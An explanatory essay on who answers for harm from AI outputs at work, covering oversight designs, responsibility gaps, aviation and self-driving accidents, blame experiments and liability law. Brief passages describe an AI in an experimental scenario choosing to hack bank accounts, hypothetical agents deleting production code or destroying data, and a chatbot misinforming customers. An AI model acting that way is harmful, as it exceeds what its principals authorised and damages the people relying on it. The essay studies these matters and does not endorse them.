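# Human accountability for AI outputs in operations, and how to weigh AI speed against safety risk

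## What it means to answer for an AI output

Organisations now use AI systems to draft procedures, recommend decisions, change software and operate live equipment, usually with a person assigned to check the result. Human accountability for AI outputs concerns what that person and the companies involved owe to others when a wrong output does damage. It also raises the practical question of how fast to work, since checking takes time and organisations adopt AI in large part to save time.

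The following factory accident is adapted from an imagined case in EHS Today's *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?* by Rick Tobin, the head of a safety-training company, with a supervisor's approval added. A machine jams regularly, and workers clear it by opening a guard and reaching in. After a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not), the safety manager asks an AI to draft a lockout procedure, which is the written steps for cutting off a machine's energy and locking it so that nobody can restart it while someone is reaching inside. The draft reads well and a supervisor approves it, but it has no step for releasing the compressed air that stays in the machine after the supply is shut. Two months later, a worker follows the procedure and reaches in, and the trapped air drives a part onto the worker's arm.

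Accidents of this kind also happen without AI. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, lockout injuries often occur when someone tries to clear a jam without de-energising the machine. The US federal workplace rule on the subject, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, already requires workers to relieve or restrain all hazardous stored energy once the locks are on, and to verify that the machine is isolated before they start work.

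### Four meanings of "responsible"

A lawyer, a manager and the worker's family might give different answers about who was responsible for an injury at work, and all be right, because "responsible" has several meanings. *Hart on Responsibility* lists four senses that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished using a story about a drunken sea captain: role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. For accidents at work, it helps to use a slightly different division: causing the harm, holding the role, deserving blame and owing compensation. Hart's liability sense covers both blame and compensation, and the capacity sense (having the abilities that a responsible agent needs) becomes one of the conditions for blame.

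Causing the harm is the least demanding of these senses. Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), a philosophy blog, gives the example of a storm that is responsible for a flood. The gap in the AI's draft helped cause the injury, and so did the supervisor's approval, the trapped air and the old habit of reaching into the machine. A cause needs neither a mind nor a duty, so an AI system can be responsible in this sense too. But helping to cause the injury does not by itself mean that the AI, or anyone else, owes the worker anything.

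Someone holds the role when a job or a law has given them the task of getting the thing right. OSHA requires the employer to establish the whole lockout programme, including procedures, training and an inspection at least once a year. The inspector must be an "authorized employee", meaning a person who fits the locks, and must not be someone who uses the procedure under inspection. Authorized employees also have their own tasks when they service a machine. They must know the type and magnitude of its energy before shutting it down, and must check the isolation afterwards. The injured worker therefore held a role too, though the employer owed that worker training and a sound procedure.

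Blame depends on what a person could control and what they knew or should have known. A supervisor who had the manufacturer's manual on the desk and skipped the page on air pressure deserves some blame. Most people would put less blame on a supervisor who had no training in pneumatics and forty documents to clear by Friday, and would want to know who set that workload.

Compensation can come from a party that nobody blames. Workers' compensation insurance, for instance, generally pays an injured employee without proof that the employer was at fault.

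Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome, accept judgment on it and put it right. It usually comes with the role, and a person can be accountable without deserving blame. For example, a plant manager who did everything reasonable to prevent an injury still has to explain it and repair the procedure. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. Somebody can be accountable to an employer or a regulator without being liable, and a company can settle a claim without explaining what happened.

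Separating the meanings of responsibility makes some common statements easier to assess. Jacob Sargent, a policy director quoted in the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AI Safety Still Needs Human Review* (2026), says that AI "does not transfer responsibility". Tobin concludes in EHS Today that the employer still owns the mistake. Both claims are well supported as far as the role is concerned, because OSHA places the duty on the employer regardless of who or what writes the first draft. Neither settles how much blame the supervisor deserves or whether the company that sold the AI should share the cost.

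*Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter from the FDA, the US drug regulator, concerns a drug manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan, that had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. Inspectors found that the firm had shipped products without process validation, the legally required work of showing that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended product. The firm replied that it did not know of the requirement because the AI agent had never told it. The FDA gave this excuse no weight and treated the failure to review the documents as the firm's own violation. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised human in its quality unit must review and clear every AI output. The letter is a limited precedent about AI because the FDA also found insects and filth in the building and missing tests for microbes,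 and it reported no injured patient.

### Three parties, and what each controls

Three parties can answer for an AI output. The operator uses, supervises or approves the output at the point of work, so both the supervisor and the injured worker are operators. The deploying organisation, which the EU's AI Act calls the "deployer", uses the AI system in its own operations. The developer builds the AI model or a commercial product that uses it.

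That last label covers a crowd. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, separates the companies that train models from those that provide platforms, connect tools or build the finished application. One company can also hold several positions at once, as when a firm builds an AI agent and deploys it on its own systems. (An agent, in this sense, is an AI system that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, often by using other software.)

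Each party can change different things about what happened in the factory.

| What someone can change | Who mainly controls it | In the lockout case |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Developer | How often drafts omit a hazard, and whether the AI warns that it lacks details of the machine |
| Data and tools | Deploying organisation, within what the product allows | Whether the AI receives the machine's manual and a current diagram of its air lines |
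| Permissions | Deploying organisation, within what the product allows | Whether the AI can only write a draft or can also publish it to the training system |
| Workload | Deploying organisation | How many drafts the supervisor checks in a day, and how long each check may take |
| Final approval | Operator, if the organisation gives that person real power to refuse | Whether the procedure reaches the shop floor |

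The data row is easy to underrate. In Tobin's version, the safety manager's whole instruction was "Create a compliant lockout procedure for clearing jams on industrial machinery", which named no machine. No model could have determined from that sentence where this machine held its air, although a better one might have responded with a question. Old records might not have helped either. *Why Your Lockout Procedures Stop Matching Reality Within 12 Months* (Nugent, 2026) describes a plant where every procedure is accurate on the first day, but six months later someone has replaced a motor, moved a guard and rerouted a pneumatic line over a weekend shutdown. An AI that works from the original documents will write a procedure for the machine as it was before those changes.

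The value of a final approval depends on the reviewer's workload. Singapore Law Watch notes that an employee who oversees 10 AI decisions a day may really review them, while one who oversees 10,000 clearly cannot, though the employer could say in both cases that a human supervises the system. Operators rarely choose how many decisions they oversee.

The person nearest an accident often has the least control over it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who takes the blame in that position a "moral crumple zone". Philosophers also worry about the opposite outcome, a "responsibility gap", in which nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for being responsible.

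### In, on and over the loop

People who design AI oversight describe the human's position relative to a "loop", the repeated cycle in which a system takes in information and produces an output.

A person in the loop approves each output before it takes effect. IMDA documents how Dayos, an enterprise software company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. When a connection between two systems fails, the agent reads the logs, identifies a probable cause and proposes a fix. A qualified engineer has to approve the fix before it runs.

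A person on the loop watches the system work and can step in. For example, a warehouse controller might follow robots on a screen while software routes them, with a stop button within reach. The robots move without the controller's approval, so the controller has to notice trouble in time to stop it.

A person over the loop sets the goals and reviews results in bulk. Dayos handles password resets and similar requests this way. The agent resolves them with the employee who asked, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of its actions every two weeks. The company accepts this because it can reverse each action.

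Documents use these terms differently, so it helps to check each one's definitions. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, an earlier Singaporean guide, uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" for the same supervisory position. It has a separate category for humans out of the loop, which includes the ride-hailing company Grab because Grab's software makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. Yet Grab continuously reviews its model's performance, which is close to what Dayos does with its password resets.

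It is still worth keeping "on" and "over" apart, because the warehouse controller can stop a collision that is about to happen, while the Dayos reviewer, reading a sample up to two weeks later, can only correct the damage and make a repeat less likely. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, which can halt or override a single output, from systemic oversight, which covers a system's behaviour over many tasks and leads to retraining or redesign.

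### Advice and action

The lockout draft was advice, so it could not hurt anyone until people approved, taught and followed it. Other AI systems take actions themselves, such as closing a valve, deleting a file or restarting a server.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) separates four successive steps, which are prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. An AI might predict that a pump's seal will burst within a day and recommend a shutdown. If an engineer then decides to turn the pump off and does so, the AI has given advice. If the AI has access to the pump's controls and permission to use them, it can also make the decision and execute it.

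IMDA distinguishes an AI agent's action-space from its autonomy. Its action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Its autonomy is how far it can decide for itself what to do. The two can vary independently, so an agent that follows a fixed script may still be able to shut down a plant.

Who is accountable depends partly on whether the AI advises or acts alone. When it advises, a person can refuse the advice before it causes harm. When it acts alone, the last human decision may have been to give it permission, perhaps months earlier and by somebody who has never seen the equipment. The person who gave permission then has at least as much to explain as the person on shift.

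In practice, it isn't always clear whether a person or the AI made a decision. CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent's engineers use, reads files freely but asks for approval before it runs a command. That approval can then stand permanently for the command or project, although CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command looks suspicious. An engineer who gave approval in March may therefore have authorised something that runs in June. An AI that only gives advice can also, in effect, make the decision if a supervisor approves every draft unread, whether from lack of time or from automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt).

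### What counts as an operational safety risk

Only some of the harms AI can cause at work are operational safety risks. The term covers injury to people, the loss of an essential service such as power, emergency calls or hospital systems, and the irreversible loss of data or equipment. Risk here means both how likely such an event is and how severe it would be.

AI failures of the same type may or may not lead to these outcomes. IMDA lists erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. An agent that books the wrong date for urgent treatment creates a safety risk, while the same erroneous action for a staff meeting is an annoyance. An agent that deletes a company's production code does lasting damage if no backup exists, but otherwise the company loses some hours. Biased hiring and leaked customer records are serious and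 have their own law, but they count as safety risks here only if they lead to one of the outcomes above.

Delay carries safety risk too. In Tobin's factory, workers had reached into the machine for years, and each week without a sound lockout procedure left them exposed. An AI that produces a first draft in seconds could shorten that exposure, provided someone who knows the machine then corrects the draft. If the draft were approved uncorrected, it could leave workers worse off than before, because they would trust a lock that did nothing about the air. An organisation in this position has to decide who will answer for the procedure if it is wrong, and how fast it can go before the added risk outweighs the time saved.

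## Who should answer: the operator, the organisation or the developer

People who argue about who should answer for an AI accident usually name the operator, the deploying organisation, the developer, or all three in proportion to what each controlled. The lockout accident is a useful test of these positions because all three parties contributed to it and none did anything outrageous.

### The operator had the last chance

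The argument for holding the operator accountable is that a machine cannot answer for a wrong output, so a person must, and the operator was the last person who could have stopped it. People who make this argument often quote a line attributed to IBM, "A computer can never be held accountable", which goes on to conclude that a computer must never make a management decision.

The line's origin is uncertain. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the image to a February 2017 Twitter post by someone who said the page came from an internal IBM training in 1979. It had reportedly turned up among their father's work documents, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times but found no copy. The page may well be genuine, since branch offices apparently produced material that nobody archived, but it is poor evidence of IBM's policy.

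Even if the line is genuine, it is a reason to keep some decisions away from computers and gives little support for blaming operators. It does not help in choosing between the supervisor and the factory's owner, because a court or regulator can hold either accountable.

A worse problem with the premise about the last chance is that it can put the victim first in line for blame. In the lockout case, the injured worker was the last person who could have prevented the injury, and had a duty to check the isolation before reaching in. Anyone who applies the premise strictly has to blame the worker ahead of the supervisor who approved the procedure, and the supervisor ahead of whoever assigned forty documents without providing training. But the last person in a sequence of events may have had little power to change the outcome.

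Making one named person accountable has practical value. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, so everyone in the cockpit knows whose job it is. People who expect to answer for a check also have a reason to do it well. But that incentive works only if they are able to do the check, and arguing for the rule on this basis assumes that they are.

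### The organisation set the conditions

The deploying organisation chose the AI tool, decided how many drafts the supervisor would check and set the deadline. It also keeps the money that faster work saves. One argument for holding it responsible is that a party should answer for an error it made likely and could have made less likely. Another is that a party that gains from a risk should bear the resulting losses.

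The premise about control is strong in the lockout case because the factory could have attached the machine's manual to the request, sent the draft to someone who knew pneumatics or halved the supervisor's paperwork. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with human staff. A company generally cannot escape liability by pointing to an employee's independent decision. If it could escape liability by pointing to the "autonomy" of an AI agent doing the same task, it would have another reason to replace the employee.

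The factory's gain is a good reason to make it pay for the injured arm, since it can then weigh the cost of accidents against its savings. But the gain doesn't show that anyone at the factory behaved badly. A charity hospital that earns nothing from an AI tool could use it as carelessly as a company that earns a great deal from it.

"The organisation" is also a difficult answer because it names nobody in particular. If the factory accepts responsibility as a company, but no manager has to explain why the supervisor had forty documents to clear, the workload will probably be the same next month. A small manufacturer that buys a widely used product also cannot look inside the model, and may have only the seller's word for how well the product works.

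### The developer can find what users cannot

A developer should answer for defects that no user could have found with reasonable care. Users cannot guard against defects they cannot detect, and the developer, who built the product, had the best opportunity to test it.

The Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, fits this argument. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes six known accidents in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. When a technician rapidly entered a particular incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician gave the dose again. Patients' reports of pain were the technician's only sign that the radiation had been delivered. By the time the accidents became widely public, months of inquiry had already attributed the fault to the manufacturer.

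Anyone who knew the machine, by contrast, could have seen that the lockout draft left out the step for the trapped air. This seems to clear the developer only if the defect is that one missing step. Suppose the product leaves out stored energy in one draft out of fifty. A competent supervisor can catch the omission in a single draft but can't learn the rate from it, and the factory needs the rate to decide how carefully to check. A developer who measured the rate and kept it quiet should answer for that, even if a good reviewer would have caught this particular error. So should a developer who sold the product for safety procedures without ever measuring the rate.

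But the developer is responsible for how the product behaves across many customers, and much of what went wrong in this case was specific to the factory.

### Dividing responsibility by control

The obvious compromise is to divide responsibility according to each party's control, on the grounds that people are responsible for what they control and several parties control an AI output. This is the most convincing of the four positions as an account of blame, but it needs some changes.

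A person's blame does not shrink because others are also at fault. If two night guards both fall asleep, each deserves full blame for sleeping, and employing a third guard who also sleeps would not reduce it. Shares of compensation do have to add up to one hundred per cent, and people can easily make the mistake of dividing blame the same way.

Each party's share of the blame should depend on the control it had or should have had, because a party can reduce its own control. A factory that never asks the seller for test results knows less about the risk and so has less control over it, but this should not reduce its share of the blame.

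When responsibility is divided among many people, each may feel no duty to explain what happened. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands" in 1996. An organisation can avoid it by making one named person solely responsible for explaining what happened, even though the blame may lie with several others.

### The responsibility gap

All four positions assume that somebody had enough control to be responsible. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that with some machines nobody does. He started from the traditional condition that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can influence its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine fixes its behaviour in advance, and an operator with the manual can then take over control. A machine that learns keeps changing its behaviour after it leaves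 the maker, so neither maker nor operator can fully predict or control it. Matthias argued that it would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible. He did not expect society to give up such machines, so he concluded that there would be harms for which nobody is responsible in the traditional sense.

The answer depends on how precisely a person must be able to predict a harm to be responsible for it. Nobody could have known that the AI would leave the air out of this particular draft, but people who use these systems know that drafts sometimes omit things, and that someone can lose an arm if a lockout procedure is incomplete. Someone who throws bricks off a roof without looking can't predict which passer-by they will hit, but is still responsible. If knowing the general danger is enough to make someone responsible, Matthias's responsibility gap mostly closes.

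Some philosophers deny the gap on other grounds. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that our practices of holding one another responsible are more flexible than Matthias supposed. Maximilian Kiener thinks the problem is an abundance of responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) explains his idea as a difficulty in attributing responsibility among several possible moral agents. This fits the factory well, since the safety manager, the supervisor, the supervisor's boss and the developer could all plausibly be held responsible.

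John Danaher accepted that responsibility gaps exist and argued that they are sometimes welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he pointed out that some choices are wrong in some respect whatever a person decides, and that making them is a heavy burden. Choosing which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed might be an example. Delegating such choices to a machine could relieve people of part of that burden. This argument doesn't apply to the lockout case, where releasing the air would have wronged nobody.

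There may still be occasional cases where nobody deserves blame. Suppose a company tests an agent for months, limits its permissions and supervises it well, and the agent then destroys data in a way nobody had seen before. Perhaps nobody is to blame, just as nobody may be to blame for a freak fracture in a well-maintained crane. The company would still owe its customers an explanation, and probably money too. Matthias's argument is much less worrying once we separate blame from those other duties.

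### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to specify what kind of control would prevent a responsibility gap. They took the term "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons and gave it two conditions, which they called tracking and tracing. Both apply to the whole arrangement of people and machines, and neither requires a person to approve every output.

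Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If those reasons or facts changed, its behaviour should change to match. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others could rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

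The lockout case fails the tracking condition. The relevant reason was to protect the worker's arm, and the relevant fact was that air remained in the machine. The safety manager's request did not name the machine, so the draft would have been the same if the energy had been stored in a spring or a hydraulic line. The review was a chance to match the draft to the real machine, but the supervisor did not know enough to do so.

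Tracing probably fails as well, even though the procedure was signed, because tracing requires somebody who understood what they were approving. The supervisor did not understand the pneumatics and may not have known how often AI drafts leave out hazards. The safety manager might have known more about the machine but did not describe it when asking for the procedure. The factory could have met both conditions by giving the AI the manual and a current diagram of the air lines, and having a technician who knew the usual faults of AI drafts try the procedure on the machine.

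The account helps to diagnose a lack of control but does not settle who is to blame for it. Reasons can also conflict within a company. A system that drafts procedures as fast as production managers want is responding to those managers' reasons, so a factory has to decide whose reasons count before it can test for tracking.

### Air France 447 and the moral crumple zone

Elish describes a "moral crumple zone", in which an operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, protecting the technology's reputation. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

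One of the main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. In normal operation, an Airbus's computers override any command that would make the aircraft stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. On this flight, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without that reading, the autopilot could not work, and the aircraft switched to a mode that gave the pilots control without protection against stalling.

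One of the junior pilots pulled the stick back, which raised the nose, although the remedy for a stall is to lower it. The angle eventually became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the stall warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

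The French investigators attributed the crash to several factors, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's training, communication and responses. American news coverage focused on the pilots. CNN's story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also finds a bias in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a handover that then goes badly counts as the pilot's failure.

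The pilots still bear some blame. Elish writes that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft they monitored more than they flew, and people's skills fade when automation takes over the work. The airline and the manufacturer had much more influence over that than the pilots did.

Elish draws on a handful of well-known accidents and their press coverage, which can't show how common moral crumple zones are. She offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample. She also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, so her argument is about who takes the blame when automation fails and isn't a reason to remove it.

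### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver at the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed her looking down until just before the impact. Elish recounts that, within days, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

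The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its final report in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to prevent needless emergency braking. Uber had also set the Volvo's own automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

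The investigators found serious faults in how the company managed safety. Its self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Some months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Managers could use recordings from cameras in the cars to check whether drivers were watching the road, but they rarely did.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It added that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or soften the impact. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of its drivers and its failure to deal with the complacency that automation produces. They also included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and weak oversight by the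 state of Arizona.

In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Police said her phone had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to it and had been looking at work messages. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

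Tempe therefore fits the idea of a moral crumple zone less well than its reputation suggests. Vasquez had a clear task, a working brake pedal and, in the NTSB's judgment, probably enough time to use it. She deserves some blame, even though Uber had put her alone in a car that usually drove itself, in a job that people are known to do badly, and had seldom checked her work. But it seems unfair that the only person convicted was the one with the least say in how Uber ran its tests.

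### Whom people blame in experiments

Press coverage and a few prosecutions cannot show how the ordinary people who sit on juries would judge such cases. Joseph Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (2022), ran experiments with American adults eligible for jury service. In the first, 30 participants read sixteen short accident reports in which a car's AI had instructed the human driver to take over before the crash. They rated fault from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), and the average was 12.5. When Avery replaced the AI with its developers for another 30 people, the average was again about 12.5. With the company that built the AI, it was 15.4. Ratings of blame, causation and legal liability followed much the same pattern.

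Another experiment is closer to the lockout case because the human reviews a recommendation. An AI advised a judge to set bail at $40,000 when about $5,000 would have been more usual, possibly because of racial bias, and the judge followed the advice. The 65 people who read this version put fault at an average of 37.6 on the same type of scale, towards the judge. Another 65 read that the advice came from a human expert, and their average was 46.8, not significantly different from an even split. People therefore blamed the judge more for following an AI's advice than for following a human expert's. Participants also rated the AI's moral capacity far below that of either human, and Avery suggests that fault moves to whoever seems capable of moral choice.

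Information about handoffs can change this bias. In a further study with 80 participants, the half who also read that research shows handoffs put the person receiving them at a disadvantage averaged 49.4, against 38.3 for the others. However, they read a blunt statement that handoffs set the recipient up for failure, whereas real jurors would probably also hear an expert for the other side.

On Avery's main scale, people can assign more fault to one party only by assigning less to the other. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, avoided this by asking 250 participants to rate the driver, the car and its manufacturer separately. Each participant read one of five versions of a crash in which the car suddenly demanded that the driver take over. The driver was either attentive or distracted for a short or long time,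 by choice (e.g. looking for a podcast) or because their mind had wandered. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to prevent the crash but did not blame them any less. On a 100-point scale, they rated the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more responsible than the manufacturer. They blamed drivers whose minds had wandered no less than those who had chosen to do something else.

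People may even take this extra responsibility on themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues ran four studies, with about 1,800 participants in total, on mistakes by two-member teams that processed bank loans. The descriptions did not reveal which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI rather than a person, including when they imagined being that human. The most likely explanation in the data was that participants saw the AI as less autonomous. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

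However, participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) blamed the AI more than the user when the AI chose the harmful act. In one scenario, a user told an AI to make money and the AI decided to do it by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, a different group gave the user 87 and the AI 47. In a later experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had neglected or ignored security testing. Ratings of the user fell, while ratings of the AI barely changed.

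One plausible explanation for the differing results is that people blame whoever seems to have had a choice. In the driving and bail scenarios, the human acts after the machine and appears free to correct it. In the hacking scenario, the human gives a harmless instruction and the machine then chooses the crime. If so, a supervisor who approves an AI draft should expect more blame than an engineer who gives an agent a reasonable goal. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments involved a factory accident.

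People may still be held responsible for harm blamed on an AI, because an AI cannot pay. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 199 participants acted as mock jurors and divided fault for harms involving generative AI. At first they could assign some fault to the AI, and 36% of those in the analysis did so at least once. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that provided the AI.

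One participant's figures show how the researchers measured the change. This participant had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. If the AI's 15% had all gone to the company, the company's share would have risen to 55%. If it had been divided in proportion to the other shares, the victim would have had about 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The participant instead gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell.

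In 73% of the cases in which participants had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share of the blame went to the user or the victim, even though the company could have absorbed all of it. Much of this happened because everyone's share grew in proportion. After the researchers allowed for that, only 27% of the cases still showed a shift towards the user or victim. The 27% figure is the better measure of bias, but the 73% figure matters to anyone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee.

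Operators feel less responsible for an outcome when an AI leaves them only one possible action. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 participants to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. They also felt that they had known less and done less to cause it. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants with one action did not hold the developer more responsible instead.

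These are people's feelings about themselves, so they don't show how an observer would judge those people. They still pose a problem for anyone designing oversight. In this task, the design that prevented the most crashes gave the overseer only one option, and so nothing to decide. The group with that design was the only one that made better decisions than the rest.

### When an operator can fairly take the blame

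Public judgment is evidently a poor guide to fairness here, since people blame operators even when they can see the operator was unable to help. The arguments and the accidents suggest that blaming an operator is fair only if the operator had knowledge, time, authority and a real alternative.

The operator has to understand the work well enough to recognise an error, and to know what kinds of error the AI tends to make. A supervisor with no training in pneumatics lacks the first kind of knowledge, however carefully they read the AI's output.

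People need enough time to use what they know. A driver whose car has been steering itself needs time to regain a sense of the road before acting sensibly. For a reviewer, simple arithmetic will often reveal a shortage of time. If a proper check takes an hour and the supervisor has ten free hours before Friday to clear forty documents, thirty will go out without a proper check.

Authority means that the operator can refuse an output or stop a machine, and that others will respect the decision. According to Elish, the operators during the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant knew that the system was malfunctioning but lacked enough information or authority to correct it.

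A real alternative is a choice that could lead to a better result. The drone overseers could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of their decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice, and warn that designers may be tempted to offer such choices to make an overseer appear to be in control. The factory could easily create a pseudo-choice by accident. If rejecting the draft means that workers keep reaching into the machine with no procedure, the supervisor also needs the power to keep the machine shut down until someone writes a sound procedure.

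These conditions concern what an operator could have done, so a careless operator cannot escape blame just by claiming to have been too busy or too poorly trained. A supervisor who understood pneumatics, had a free afternoon and the power to refuse, and signed without reading meets all four and deserves the blame. Operators can also be at fault for lacking one of the conditions, for example if they skipped training that the employer offered or watched a show while the car drove. They are then to blame for that earlier choice. A driver whose attention drifts after hours of uneventful monitoring should not be blamed in the same way, even though the participants in the driving study treated the two kinds of driver alike.

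A supervisor who knows that forty documents are too many to check, but signs them all anyway, is a harder case. Lack of time may excuse missing the trapped air, but it doesn't excuse signing unread documents when workers will take the signature to mean that someone has checked them. The supervisor should have left the unread documents unsigned and told a manager why. If the supervisor would have lost the job for doing that, most of the blame belongs to the manager responsible for that threat.

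## Who is liable in law, and who pays

An injured person cannot sue an AI system, so they need legal grounds to sue a person or a company. Human approval of the AI's output strengthens the defendant's position on some of these grounds and weakens it on others.

### The employer and its staff

In common-law countries such as the United States, Britain and Canada, an employer is liable for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if its management did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The claimant must show that an employee was careless, that this caused the harm and that the employee was doing the employer's work at the time.

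Human approval makes a claim against the employer easier because the claimant can point to a human error. If a supervisor carelessly signs an AI draft and a visitor to the factory is hurt as a result, the employer is liable for the supervisor's carelessness. If an agent acted without approval, the claimant has to find an earlier human error, perhaps by whoever gave the agent permission to act.

The claimant can also argue that the organisation itself was negligent. The claimant must then prove that the organisation owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the loss. An approval can help the defence here, because review by a competent person with enough time is good evidence that the organisation took care. But a log showing that one untrained supervisor approved thirty safety documents in an hour would help the claimant more than no log at all.

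*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot that advised a customer directly, with no employee involved. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no such refund after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew, and then applied for the reduced fare, which Air Canada refused.

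Moffatt brought a claim for negligent misrepresentation to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small disputes online. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page more than another.

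Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees, and Air Canada said it would comply. The ruling does not bind other courts, and Air Canada had offered little evidence about how the chatbot worked or how the airline checked its answers. A company with good records of testing might be better able to show that it took reasonable care, but it would still struggle to persuade a court that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

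### Injuries at work

The worker in the lockout case probably could not sue the factory for negligence in most of the United States. State laws generally bar such claims in return for workers' compensation, which requires the worker to show only that the injury arose from the job, regardless of who approved the procedure. But the bar protects only the employer, so the worker can still sue other companies, including the maker of the machine and the seller of the AI product. American law therefore gives an injured employee a strong reason to pursue the developer, even when the employer made most of the mistakes.

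Safety regulators can act even if the worker makes no claim. If an employer in the United States contests an OSHA citation, the government generally has to show that a safety standard applied, that the employer did not meet it, that workers were exposed to the hazard, and that the employer knew of the violation or could have known with reasonable diligence. A supervisor's knowledge usually counts as the employer's. So if the supervisor noticed that the draft did not address the air and approved it anyway, the approval would help prove the violation.

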